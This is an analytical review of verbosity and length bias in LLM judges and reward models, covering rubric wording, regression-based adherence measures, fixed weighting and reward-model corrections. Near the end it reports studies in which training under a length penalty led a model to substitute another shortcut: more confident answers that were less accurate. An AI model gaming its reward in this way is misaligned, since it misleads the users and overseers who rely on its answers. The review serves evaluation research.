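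Results are less favourable on LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The rubric alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%, while the other four judges' accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. Superficial appeal covers more than length, so this is only a hint that the rubric increased Llama's length bias.

Soumik's results suggest that prompts designed to make a judge more careful can make it favour longer answers more strongly. He didn't test any wording that discourages verbosity, so his results can't show that such wording fails. He suggests telling judges to ignore formatting, since most of them strongly preferred answers in markdown, but he didn't test that instruction either.

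### How much the wording of a criterion matters

Research on criteria other than length gives a rough idea of how much judges respond to written instructions. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judges increasingly detailed instructions and compared their scores with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked about quality in general. Naming the criterion raised it to 0.468, and including a full rubric raised it only to 0.469.

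A short sentence about length might do as much as a long one, but instructions about length differ from descriptions of coherence. If a judge's default idea of coherence already resembles the human raters' idea, a longer description has little left to change. To follow a rule to ignore length, the judge has to override a default. The effect of this rule could be much larger, because the rule conflicts with what the judge would otherwise do, or smaller, because the default is hard to override. Correlations with human ratings don't distinguish between these possibilities.

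*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language-model judges, gives a reason to expect the wording to have less effect. It cites research in which judges often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and confused criteria such as fluency and relevance. Such a judge, told to penalize verbosity, might still treat padding as thoroughness and reward it. Separately, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that a judge can give conciseness so little weight that a low mark for it barely changes the overall verdict.

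If the main problem is how judges interpret the instruction, a more specific one should work better. For instance, "count repeated points once" leaves less to interpret than "ignore length". A test could compare the two instructions on the same padded pairs, with a third prompt that contains neither.

### Handling verbosity outside the judge's prompt

Some researchers avoid relying on the judge to apply a rule about verbosity. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, used a separate prompt to score each answer's superficial quality, which includes its verbosity, fluency and engaging tone. They then subtracted this score from the judge's ordinary one:

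$$\hat{P} = P - \alpha Q$$

Here $P$ is the ordinary score and $Q$ is the score for superficial quality, both adjusted to the same scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of $Q$ to subtract. The developer sets $\alpha$, whereas under a neutrality instruction the judge model determines how much weight length receives. However, $\alpha$ applies to superficial quality as a whole, not just to length.

The researchers tested three versions of the separate prompt on LLMBar, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The best version raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 69.8%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points on each of the four adversarial sets, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, but fell from 88.0% to 83.5% on the natural set, which is closer to ordinary use. The other two versions produced similar gains and slightly larger losses.

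This pattern suggests some over-correction. When the researchers increased $\alpha$ beyond about 0.8, accuracy fell on both the natural and adversarial sets. They point out that people also prefer detailed and fluent answers, so it would be unreasonable to remove these qualities from the evaluation entirely. $Q$ combines verbosity with fluency and tone, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gain or loss came from verbosity.

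*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), the source of the mathematics items that Yin and colleagues used, instead trains a second model to review the judge's verdict. The second model receives the question, the candidate answers, the verdict, and a definition of verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. Its input also includes the identity of the judge model and a note that larger models tend to be more reliable. It then outputs whether it detects a bias, and the judge can use this feedback to reconsider its verdict.

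Yin and colleagues compare such outside criticism with a version in which the judge criticises its own verdict. In both versions, the wording about verbosity applies to a verdict already made, so the model has a specific choice to check. That may be easier than keeping a general rule in mind while comparing two answers. But a critique also gives the judge a second attempt, which can correct mistakes unrelated to length. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would need a control in which the judge reviews its verdict without any mention of verbosity.

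## Conciseness as one criterion in a scoring rubric

Many rubrics list conciseness alongside other criteria instead of giving the judge a separate rule about length. The judge then has to detect wordiness and also count it in the overall verdict. It can give a padded answer a low mark for conciseness and still pick that answer as the winner. A sharper definition of wordiness might help if the judge fails to detect padding, but it won't help if the judge detects the padding and doesn't count it in the verdict.

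### Recognising a wordy answer

Evidence on whether language-model judges recognize verbosity is mixed. In the CALM experiments by Ye and colleagues, two judges nearly always identified verbosity when asked to look for biases. Marking an answer for brevity seems to be harder. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three language-model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges were a good substitute for people on criteria about causes and suggested actions, but they agreed with people less on brevity. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, a higher share than the human raters did.

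The human raters were not unanimous on the brevity of any explanation, and the study treats brevity as a subjective criterion that needs calibration. The judges' low agreement with them on 24 items is therefore weak evidence that the judges were wrong. The high pass rate matters more, because a criterion that nearly every answer passes seldom distinguishes between two answers. If 90% of answers pass and the two answers in a pair are independent, they get different marks in only 18% of pairs, compared with 50% of pairs when half of answers pass.

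### Five criteria and an overall verdict

*Style Outweighs Substance*, from September 2024, is the best-known evidence that judges can identify concise answers but don't factor conciseness into their verdicts. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, an early GPT-4.

The benchmark's original prompt instructs the judge to consider whether answers are "helpful, relevant, and concise", and defines concise as clear and not verbose or excessive. The researchers replaced it with a prompt that requires separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict. Under conciseness, an answer should not ramble or include unnecessary details. The new prompt also instructs the judge not to favour longer responses. It assigns no weights to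 the five criteria.

Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored a set of models this way. The models were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, plus some older GPT models and a very weak one with 125 million parameters. For each judge, the researchers correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores.

| Criterion | Average Pearson correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
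|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

A second experiment altered the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again under the same instructions. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the model's score by 63%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and making their vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%. These reductions are relative, so a 63% loss would take a win rate of 40% down to about 15%.

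The researchers conclude that judges reweight the criteria they are given, favouring style and completeness. If that is right, a judge can score every response for conciseness and the scores can still have almost no effect on which response wins. However, neither experiment establishes this for conciseness.

### Why a weak correlation doesn't mean a weak criterion

A criterion can count fully towards a total score and still be uncorrelated with it. Suppose a judge gives each of five models a mark out of ten for completeness and another for conciseness, then adds the two marks.

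| Invented marks | Completeness | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Model E | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Completeness correlates with the total at 0.89 and conciseness at exactly 0, although a point on either adds the same amount to the total. Conciseness still affects the totals, since it brings B level with E and A level with D. Its correlation is zero because models that gain points on conciseness tend to lose them on completeness.

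An appendix to *Style Outweighs Substance* applies factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions underlying several correlated scores, to GPT-4o's marks. The analysis used 12,000 judgments per criterion and found three dimensions, which the researchers call quality, accuracy and brevity.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 |
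| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 |

Each number shows how strongly a criterion goes with a dimension. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated with one another, multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives the correlation that the analysis implies between two criteria. For conciseness and completeness, this is

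$$(-0.103)(0.839) + (-0.023)(0.359) + (0.598)(-0.308) \approx -0.28$$

The same calculation gives −0.29 for conciseness and style, and close to 0 for conciseness with correctness or safety.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how conciseness would correlate with the total score, assuming the marks for each criterion are equally spread out. If a judge weighted all five criteria equally, the correlation would be about +0.12. If it ignored conciseness and added up the other four marks, the correlation would be about −0.20. The reported correlation is 0.114, so by this estimate the result that appears to show judges ignoring conciseness is closer to what equal weighting would produce.

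The match is partly luck. The factor analysis covers individual judgments by one judge, while the published correlations compare whole models and average over four judges. Criteria can be related differently at these two levels. The number of models is also small. Twelve thousand judgments per criterion would fit 12 models, each with 500 answers judged in both orders. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.114 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to +0.65, which includes both estimates, so the published correlation is too imprecise to distinguish a judge that ignores conciseness from one that counts it equally.

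The near-perfect correlation for style has a similar problem. The models ranged from barely coherent to GPT-4, and almost any measure of quality would rank them in much the same order, so the correlation doesn't show that style caused the verdicts.

### What the compression removed

The compression experiment is better evidence in one respect, because it changes the answers directly. But the rewrite instructions went well beyond removing padding. GPT-4o mini had to remove helpful tips and commentary, delete code comments and turn lists into blocks of text, while preserving the core meaning.

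The paper includes one example, an answer about building a chatbot that can read spreadsheets and PDF files. The compressed version drops an enthusiastic opening and a closing "good luck", which few readers would miss. It also drops the explanation of what each PDF library is for and the name of one suggested language-processing library. Someone who wanted to build the chatbot might well prefer the longer version.

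The rubric itself may explain part of the loss. Its style criterion rewards a conversational and friendly tone, which the rewrite removed on purpose. A judge that applied all five criteria faithfully could give the compressed answer a higher mark for conciseness but lower marks for style and completeness, and so a lower total. The published losses are for the overall score, so they don't show whether the judge scored the compressed answers higher for conciseness.

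The comparison with factual errors is also uneven. In the printed example, the error changes one bullet point in an answer several hundred words long, while the compression changes nearly every line. GPT-4o mini may have missed many of the errors, in which case the 13% measures how well it detects errors more than how heavily it penalizes them.

A padded pair would avoid most of these difficulties, because its two answers should differ only in conciseness. In this experiment, the judge compared the compressed answer with the baseline model's answer, which differed in both content and length.

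Neither experiment measures the effect of the conciseness instruction, because it was in the prompt throughout. An appendix compares two prompt templates and finds that the template and the choice of baseline model affect the scores more than the other design choices do. This comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect either, because both templates ask for concise answers and they differ in many other ways.

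Later versions of the benchmark have the same limitation. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the original instructions for Arena-Hard version 2.0 tell the judge to write its own answer first and then consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. Replacing all of these instructions would change six or seven things at once. But the study uses the same 500 prompts and the same answers in every set-up, and the judge's raw outputs are public, so anyone could calculate how often each set-up favoured the longer answer.

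### Schematic adherence

Correlations treat each criterion separately. A regression can estimate what a criterion contributes while holding the others fixed, which is closer to what "weight" means. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied regression to the individual judgments of four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto. For judgment $i$, let $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ be the marks on the $k$ criteria and $o_i$ the overall verdict. The linear version is

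$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight that criterion $j$ appears to carry and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the marks don't explain. The polynomial version adds squares and products of the marks:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j} \beta_{jj} f_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_{ij} f_{il} + \epsilon_i$$

The products let the weight of one criterion depend on the score for another. For instance, conciseness might affect a judge's choice only when both answers are correct.

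Schematic adherence is the larger of the two $R^2$ values, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the regression explains. It ranges from 0, when the judge's own marks don't help predict its verdicts, to 1, when the marks fully determine them.

| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
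| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) rounds the 2025 study's results to a range of 0.10 to 0.74, so the two papers are not independent evidence. All the judges are now old, and most are small.

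About a quarter of the variation is unexplained even for GPT-4o mini. The researchers interpret this as judges failing to apply their rubric, but several other factors can lower the explained share.

The prompt is nearly the same as the 2024 prompt, but it now tells the judge to think, before giving the overall verdict, about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". If the weights vary by question, a regression with one set of weights for every question will fit badly even if the judge follows the prompt exactly. Suppose the judge counts only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half. If the two marks are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best single set of weights gives each criterion 0.5, and $R^2$ is only 0.5.

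This probably accounts for a modest part of the gap, because the marks are in fact strongly correlated. The factor analysis implies a correlation of about 0.8 between GPT-4o's correctness and style marks, which would give an $R^2$ of 0.9 in the same example. Varying weights alone could hardly lower a judge's $R^2$ to 0.10.

Failed outputs are another possible cause. When the researchers couldn't extract a mark from a judge's text, they recorded it as no preference. This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o mini, but in 13% to 21% for DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning, depending on which models it was comparing. A missing mark next to a genuine overall verdict looks like a verdict that the marks don't explain. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's adherence, but in the two set-ups that differed only in reasoning, it also cut the failures from 16.7% to 7.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore be in formatting.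 (Soumik's results are a reminder that reasoning can also increase the preference for longer answers, so better adherence need not mean less length bias.)

The researchers also ran the regression on the benchmark's final rankings, where the linear $R^2$ was 0.998. They argue that the ranking procedure hides the disorder in the individual verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of questions would remove much of the noise anyway, and a good fit is easy to get with so few models. With five criteria, the polynomial regression has 21 coefficients, so it will normally fit a dozen models perfectly whatever the judge did, and its reported $R^2$ on the rankings was 1.000. The near-perfect correlation between style and overall score in the 2024 paper also comes from aggregated scores, and individual verdicts may be much less orderly.

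### What low adherence says about length

Low schematic adherence leaves room for length bias without showing that there is any. The unexplained part of the verdicts could come from a preference for longer answers, but also from random inconsistency, the order of the answers, or a criterion that the rubric doesn't name. To find out, a researcher would need to add the difference in length to the regression:

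$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \lambda\,(L_{A,i} - L_{B,i}) + \epsilon_i$$

If a positive $o_i$ favours answer A, a positive $\lambda$ would mean that the judge favours the longer answer by more than its own marks justify.

High adherence doesn't show that a judge rewards conciseness either. A judge that decided every comparison on completeness alone would score 1, because its marks would predict its verdicts perfectly, even though conciseness had no weight. A judge that gave conciseness a negative weight and consistently rewarded rambling would also score 1. $R^2$ measures how well the marks predict the verdicts, while the coefficient on conciseness shows whether it counts and in which direction.

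A judge could still have length bias even with a sensible positive coefficient, because the bias may enter earlier, when the judge marks each criterion. If it mistakes repetition for completeness, it will give the padded answer a higher completeness mark, and its verdict can then follow from those marks without further error.

### Criteria that affect one another

The marks can mislead in this way because judges do not score the criteria independently. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges. They conclude that the judges are giving something close to a single score under several names. Some of the correlation presumably reflects real differences between the models, since a model that gets more facts right usually also gives fuller answers, and the models again ranged from very weak to GPT-4.

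Four of the ten pairs among the five criteria involve conciseness, so the finding about most pairs could hold even if conciseness is an exception. The 2024 factor analysis suggests that it is, since GPT-4o's conciseness marks there had little in common with its marks for quality. GPT-4o was tracking something distinct from quality, which is some evidence that it recognized conciseness. However, the prompt had told it that short answers "typically score higher on conciseness", and a judge could produce a similar pattern by comparing word counts.

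The style marks are harder to defend. Under the rubric's definition of style, the judge should mark down unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries, which are common forms of padding. Style and conciseness marks should therefore correlate positively to some extent, but in GPT-4o's marks the implied correlation was −0.29. Longer answers may have had other stylistic merits, such as more varied vocabulary, but the instruction to mark down padding seems to have had little effect.

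The prompt may encourage the judge to mix criteria, despite an instruction not to, because it also states that short answers typically score higher on correctness. A judge that followed this statement literally would reward brevity under both conciseness and correctness. GPT-4o apparently didn't, as its scores on the two criteria were almost uncorrelated.

One way to reduce the mixing of criteria is to ask the judge to score them one at a time. Feuer and colleagues tried this with correctness, conciseness and style. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A conciseness score therefore depends partly on what else the judge is scoring. The experiment doesn't show which conciseness scores are more accurate, because it has no independent measure of how wordy the answers were.

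### Fixing the weights outside the judge

If the judge can't be trusted to combine its marks, a developer can do so with a formula. The judge marks each criterion, and a program calculates

$$V = \sum_{j} w_j f_j$$

with weights $w_j$ that the developer chose in advance. Schematic adherence is then 1 by construction, and the judge can no longer give conciseness a mark and then ignore it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues did something similar with their separate score for superficial quality, but that score covers more than verbosity, so their results don't reveal what a fixed weight on conciseness alone would do.

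On padded pairs the arithmetic looks promising at first. If the judge ties the two answers on everything else and marks the padded one down for conciseness, any positive weight makes the shorter answer win. The trouble starts when padding also affects the other marks. Suppose positive marks favour the altered answer, and the judge gives these:

| Invented marks | Completeness | Style | Conciseness | Total, equal weights | Total, conciseness weighted 3 |
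|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer against the original | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Truncated answer against the original | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

With equal weights, the padded answer wins despite its lower conciseness score, because the padding raised its scores for completeness and style. Tripling the weight on conciseness corrects that verdict but makes the truncated answer beat the full one. The padded pair needs a weight above 2 and the truncated pair needs one below 2, so no single weight gets both right. Fixed weights can correct the way a judge combines accurate scores, but not errors in the scores themselves.

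A criterion affects a comparison only when the two answers receive different marks for it. A lenient judge, like the ones that passed 90% of the failure explanations for brevity, therefore weakens the criterion, whatever its weight in the formula. A developer could respond with a finer scale or a stricter definition of wordiness.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar take a different approach to low adherence, treating the unexplained part of the verdicts as a bias of unknown origin. Its size is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, about 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1 at its worst. They pull the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that a bias of that size is unlikely to change the results by more than a set amount. In their tests, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The adjustment may stop users from reading too much into small differences,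 but it doesn't give conciseness any more weight. If the original ranking favoured wordy models, the adjusted one will mostly favour them too.

Under the 2024 and 2025 prompts, the judge gives a mark for each criterion and then its own overall verdict, which is the data needed to test fixed weights directly. A researcher could take a set of padded pairs and calculate one signed length score from the judge's verdicts and another from the weighted marks. Both scores would use the same output, so any difference between them would come from how the marks were combined. Adding truncated pairs would show whether the weight chosen for conciseness was too high.

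## Reward models, with and without written principles

A developer can rewrite a judge's rubric or reweight its marks, but an ordinary reward model has no rubric to edit. Any preference it has for long or short answers comes from its training comparisons, so changing that preference requires changing the data, the training method or the finished model. Some developers have built reward models that take written principles as input, so it is possible to test how much the wording changes their scores, as with judges.

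### Why an ordinary reward model can't follow a rule about length

The training data for an ordinary reward model consist of questions with two answers each, one of which a person preferred. Training adjusts the model's scores $r$ to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other one's. It has no term for the reason behind the preference, so any feature that helps predict people's choices can earn a place in the score.

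Length is one such feature. Suppose a reward model's only input were which answer was longer, and people preferred the longer one 64% of the time, as AlpacaEval's crowd workers did. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's equals 0.64, so the longer answer would score $\ln(0.64/0.36) \approx 0.58$ higher. A real reward model has far more information than length, but length is easy to detect, so the model may learn to use it as a shortcut.

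A developer could still add "prefer concise answers" to the question, but the model's training doesn't teach it to treat those words as a scoring rule. They might help if the training data included users who asked for short answers and annotators who preferred answers that complied. Even then, the instruction could change the ranking only if it changed the two answers' scores by different amounts.

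In *Loose lips sink ships* (October 2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues scored 4,000 model-written answers with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that scores rose strongly with length. Some of the longer answers may have been better. To reduce the effect, they trained a large reward model together with a small one, adding random noise to the small model's input so that it would learn little besides length. They then discarded the small model, and the large model's scores varied much less with length.

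### Newer models that score verbose answers lower

Developers have since curated training data to remove the preference for longer answers. *One Bias After Another*, from March 2026, tests five reward models and finds that some are now biased toward shorter answers.

The test uses grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so the correct solutions labelled "concise" are of ordinary length. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer while keeping the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. A reward model is accurate if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one.

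| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |

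Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, or the gap in percentage points, before and after the researchers applied a correction to the finished models.

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It scored 83.7% on verbose solutions, probably because it favours long text and the long text in this test happened to be correct. The four newer models recognised correct solutions fairly well, but did worse when those solutions were verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B's error rate rose from 18.8% to 43.8% on the verbose ones.

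The researchers call this over-correction. They require only that verbosity not make an incorrect answer outscore a correct one, not that a reward model ignore length entirely. They attribute the failure to the curated training data, which is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without the curation. The data can't fully explain the size of the effect, because the three Skywork models share a training pipeline but are built on different language models, and their gaps range from 7.5 to 13.9 points.

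The verbose solutions may contain extra information as well as extra words, because the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and additional context. The researchers describe checking the original solutions for correctness, but not the rewrites. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them may have introduced some errors while tripling the length, and a reward model should score solutions with errors lower.

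The newer models show little sign of the same bias when answers vary in length naturally. In another test, each reward model scored 64 answers to each mathematics question. Averaged over questions, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four newer models, compared with +0.30 for DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, the correlation was slightly negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B (−0.06) but positive for the three Skywork models (+0.07 to +0.13). The over-correction may therefore apply mainly to answers much longer than usual. Ye and colleagues found that some prompted judges also penalised answers only once the lengthening became extreme.

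### Removing a length direction from the model

The correction in *One Bias After Another* changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it has converted the question and answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these vectors over the verbose correct solutions and again over the concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly separates verbose from concise. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along that direction:

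$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In the usual design, the last step from vector to score is linear, so $r = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b$ for some fixed weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$. Substituting the corrected vector gives

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p})$$

The factor $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p}$ is positive in a model that rewards verbosity and negative in one that penalises it, so the same correction lowers the relative score of long answers in the first and raises it in the second. This explains how it could reduce both DeBERTa's bias towards verbose solutions and AllenAI-Llama-8B's bias against them.

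The gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank in all five models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to roughly chance, which is the right result for a model that can't judge the mathematics. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped by 1.9 points.

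The practical benefit was also small for the newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. This fits the near-zero correlations on natural solutions, since removing a length direction can't change much when length has little effect on the choice.

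Like a length-controlled win rate, the correction uses no written instructions. It also can't distinguish needed detail from padding unless the model represents them along different directions.

### What training exploits once length costs something

A reward model's biases matter most when another model learns from its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, tested what happens when training penalises length directly.

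The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with Skywork-Llama-8B supplying the rewards. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. From each reward they subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}(x, y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}$$

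They ran the training with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and it got many more factual questions wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. The model's agreement with users' mistaken suggestions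 did not change significantly either.

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the original model. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, at least for this pair of models.

The researchers call the result reward bias substitution: when a correction reduces the reward from one shortcut, training pushes the model toward another. They point out that hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. A simpler explanation would also fit much of the result. A penalty on every token discourages caveats and useful working, and an answer without them will sound more confident and may be less accurate. The loss of accuracy seems the more serious problem, since accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 0.04.

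At $\lambda = 8$, the penalty lowered the reward by 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. Skywork-Llama-8B's average scores for good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 differ by about 20 points, so an extra 100 tokens could cancel a large part of a difference in quality. The same reward model already gave lower scores to verbose mathematics solutions. A weaker penalty, or one on repetition instead of on every token, might have done less harm, but the experiment didn't include a penalty on repetition.

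### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction will work in training. They distinguish a clean success, in which true quality improves and no other bias changes, from substitution, in which another bias changes and true quality does not improve. In their terms, over-correction means that quality falls without any such change. (They have a further category for corrections that improve quality but also shift another bias.)

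Their proof uses a simple model with three features. Suppose these are length, confidence and accuracy, each scaled to have a variance of 1. A reward model adds up all three, although only accuracy matters. A developer removes length from the sum. If training starts from a model whose answers have correlations $\rho$ between these features, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, the correction changes the trained model's averages by

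$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta} \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, accuracy}}}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point.

For example, length might have a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and +0.3 with accuracy in the starting model's answers. If $\beta$ is 1, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by 0.3. If longer answers were instead less accurate, the same correction would improve accuracy. The reward model would get the same test scores in both cases, because the correlations come from the starting model's answers, not the test set.

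A reward model can show little length bias on a test and still be biased in use. One published calibration method adjusts rewards according to how they vary with length over a whole collection of prompts. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers to a question compares only answers to that question. Within prompts, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On the mathematics problems, calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

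The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm a clean success. In five, including *One Bias After Another*, true quality fell in at least one setting. The researchers recommend optimising against the corrected reward model and then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. A developer who changes a judge's rubric to discourage verbosity has the same reason to measure all four if the judge's verdicts will train a model.

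### A reward model that reads principles

Reward models that take written principles let developers change the scoring criteria without retraining. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built one from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model. It receives a principle, a question and a list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. In this respect it resembles a prompted judge more than an ordinary reward model, though its developers trained it specifically to follow principles.

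The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, logic, structure, style and tone, and used 150 of them for training. Several language models answered each question, and four others (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged how well the answers followed the principle. A program combined their verdicts into a consensus ranking. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, mainly rewarding it for agreeing with the consensus ranking.

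The most relevant results on length come from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its hard setting, the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one is detailed and neatly formatted. In the easy setting, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The researchers gave RewardAnything and other models a principle that put factual accuracy above presentation and length, but some of the comparison figures come from earlier papers that may not have used it.

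| Model | Type | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained to read principles | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | General-purpose | 85.7% | 69.5% | 16.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Reward model that reasons in text | 89.5% | 76.7% | 12.8 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Ordinary reward model | 81.0% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
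| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Ordinary reward model | 89.3% | 52.6% | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | Ordinary reward model | 87.1% | 35.3% | 51.8 |

RewardAnything has the highest accuracy in the hard setting. The difference in accuracy between the settings is a better guide to bias, because it shows how much accuracy depends on which answer has the elaborate style. This difference is similar to the length gap for the vision-language judges, except that style here includes formatting as well as length. It is large for ordinary reward models and small for RewardAnything.

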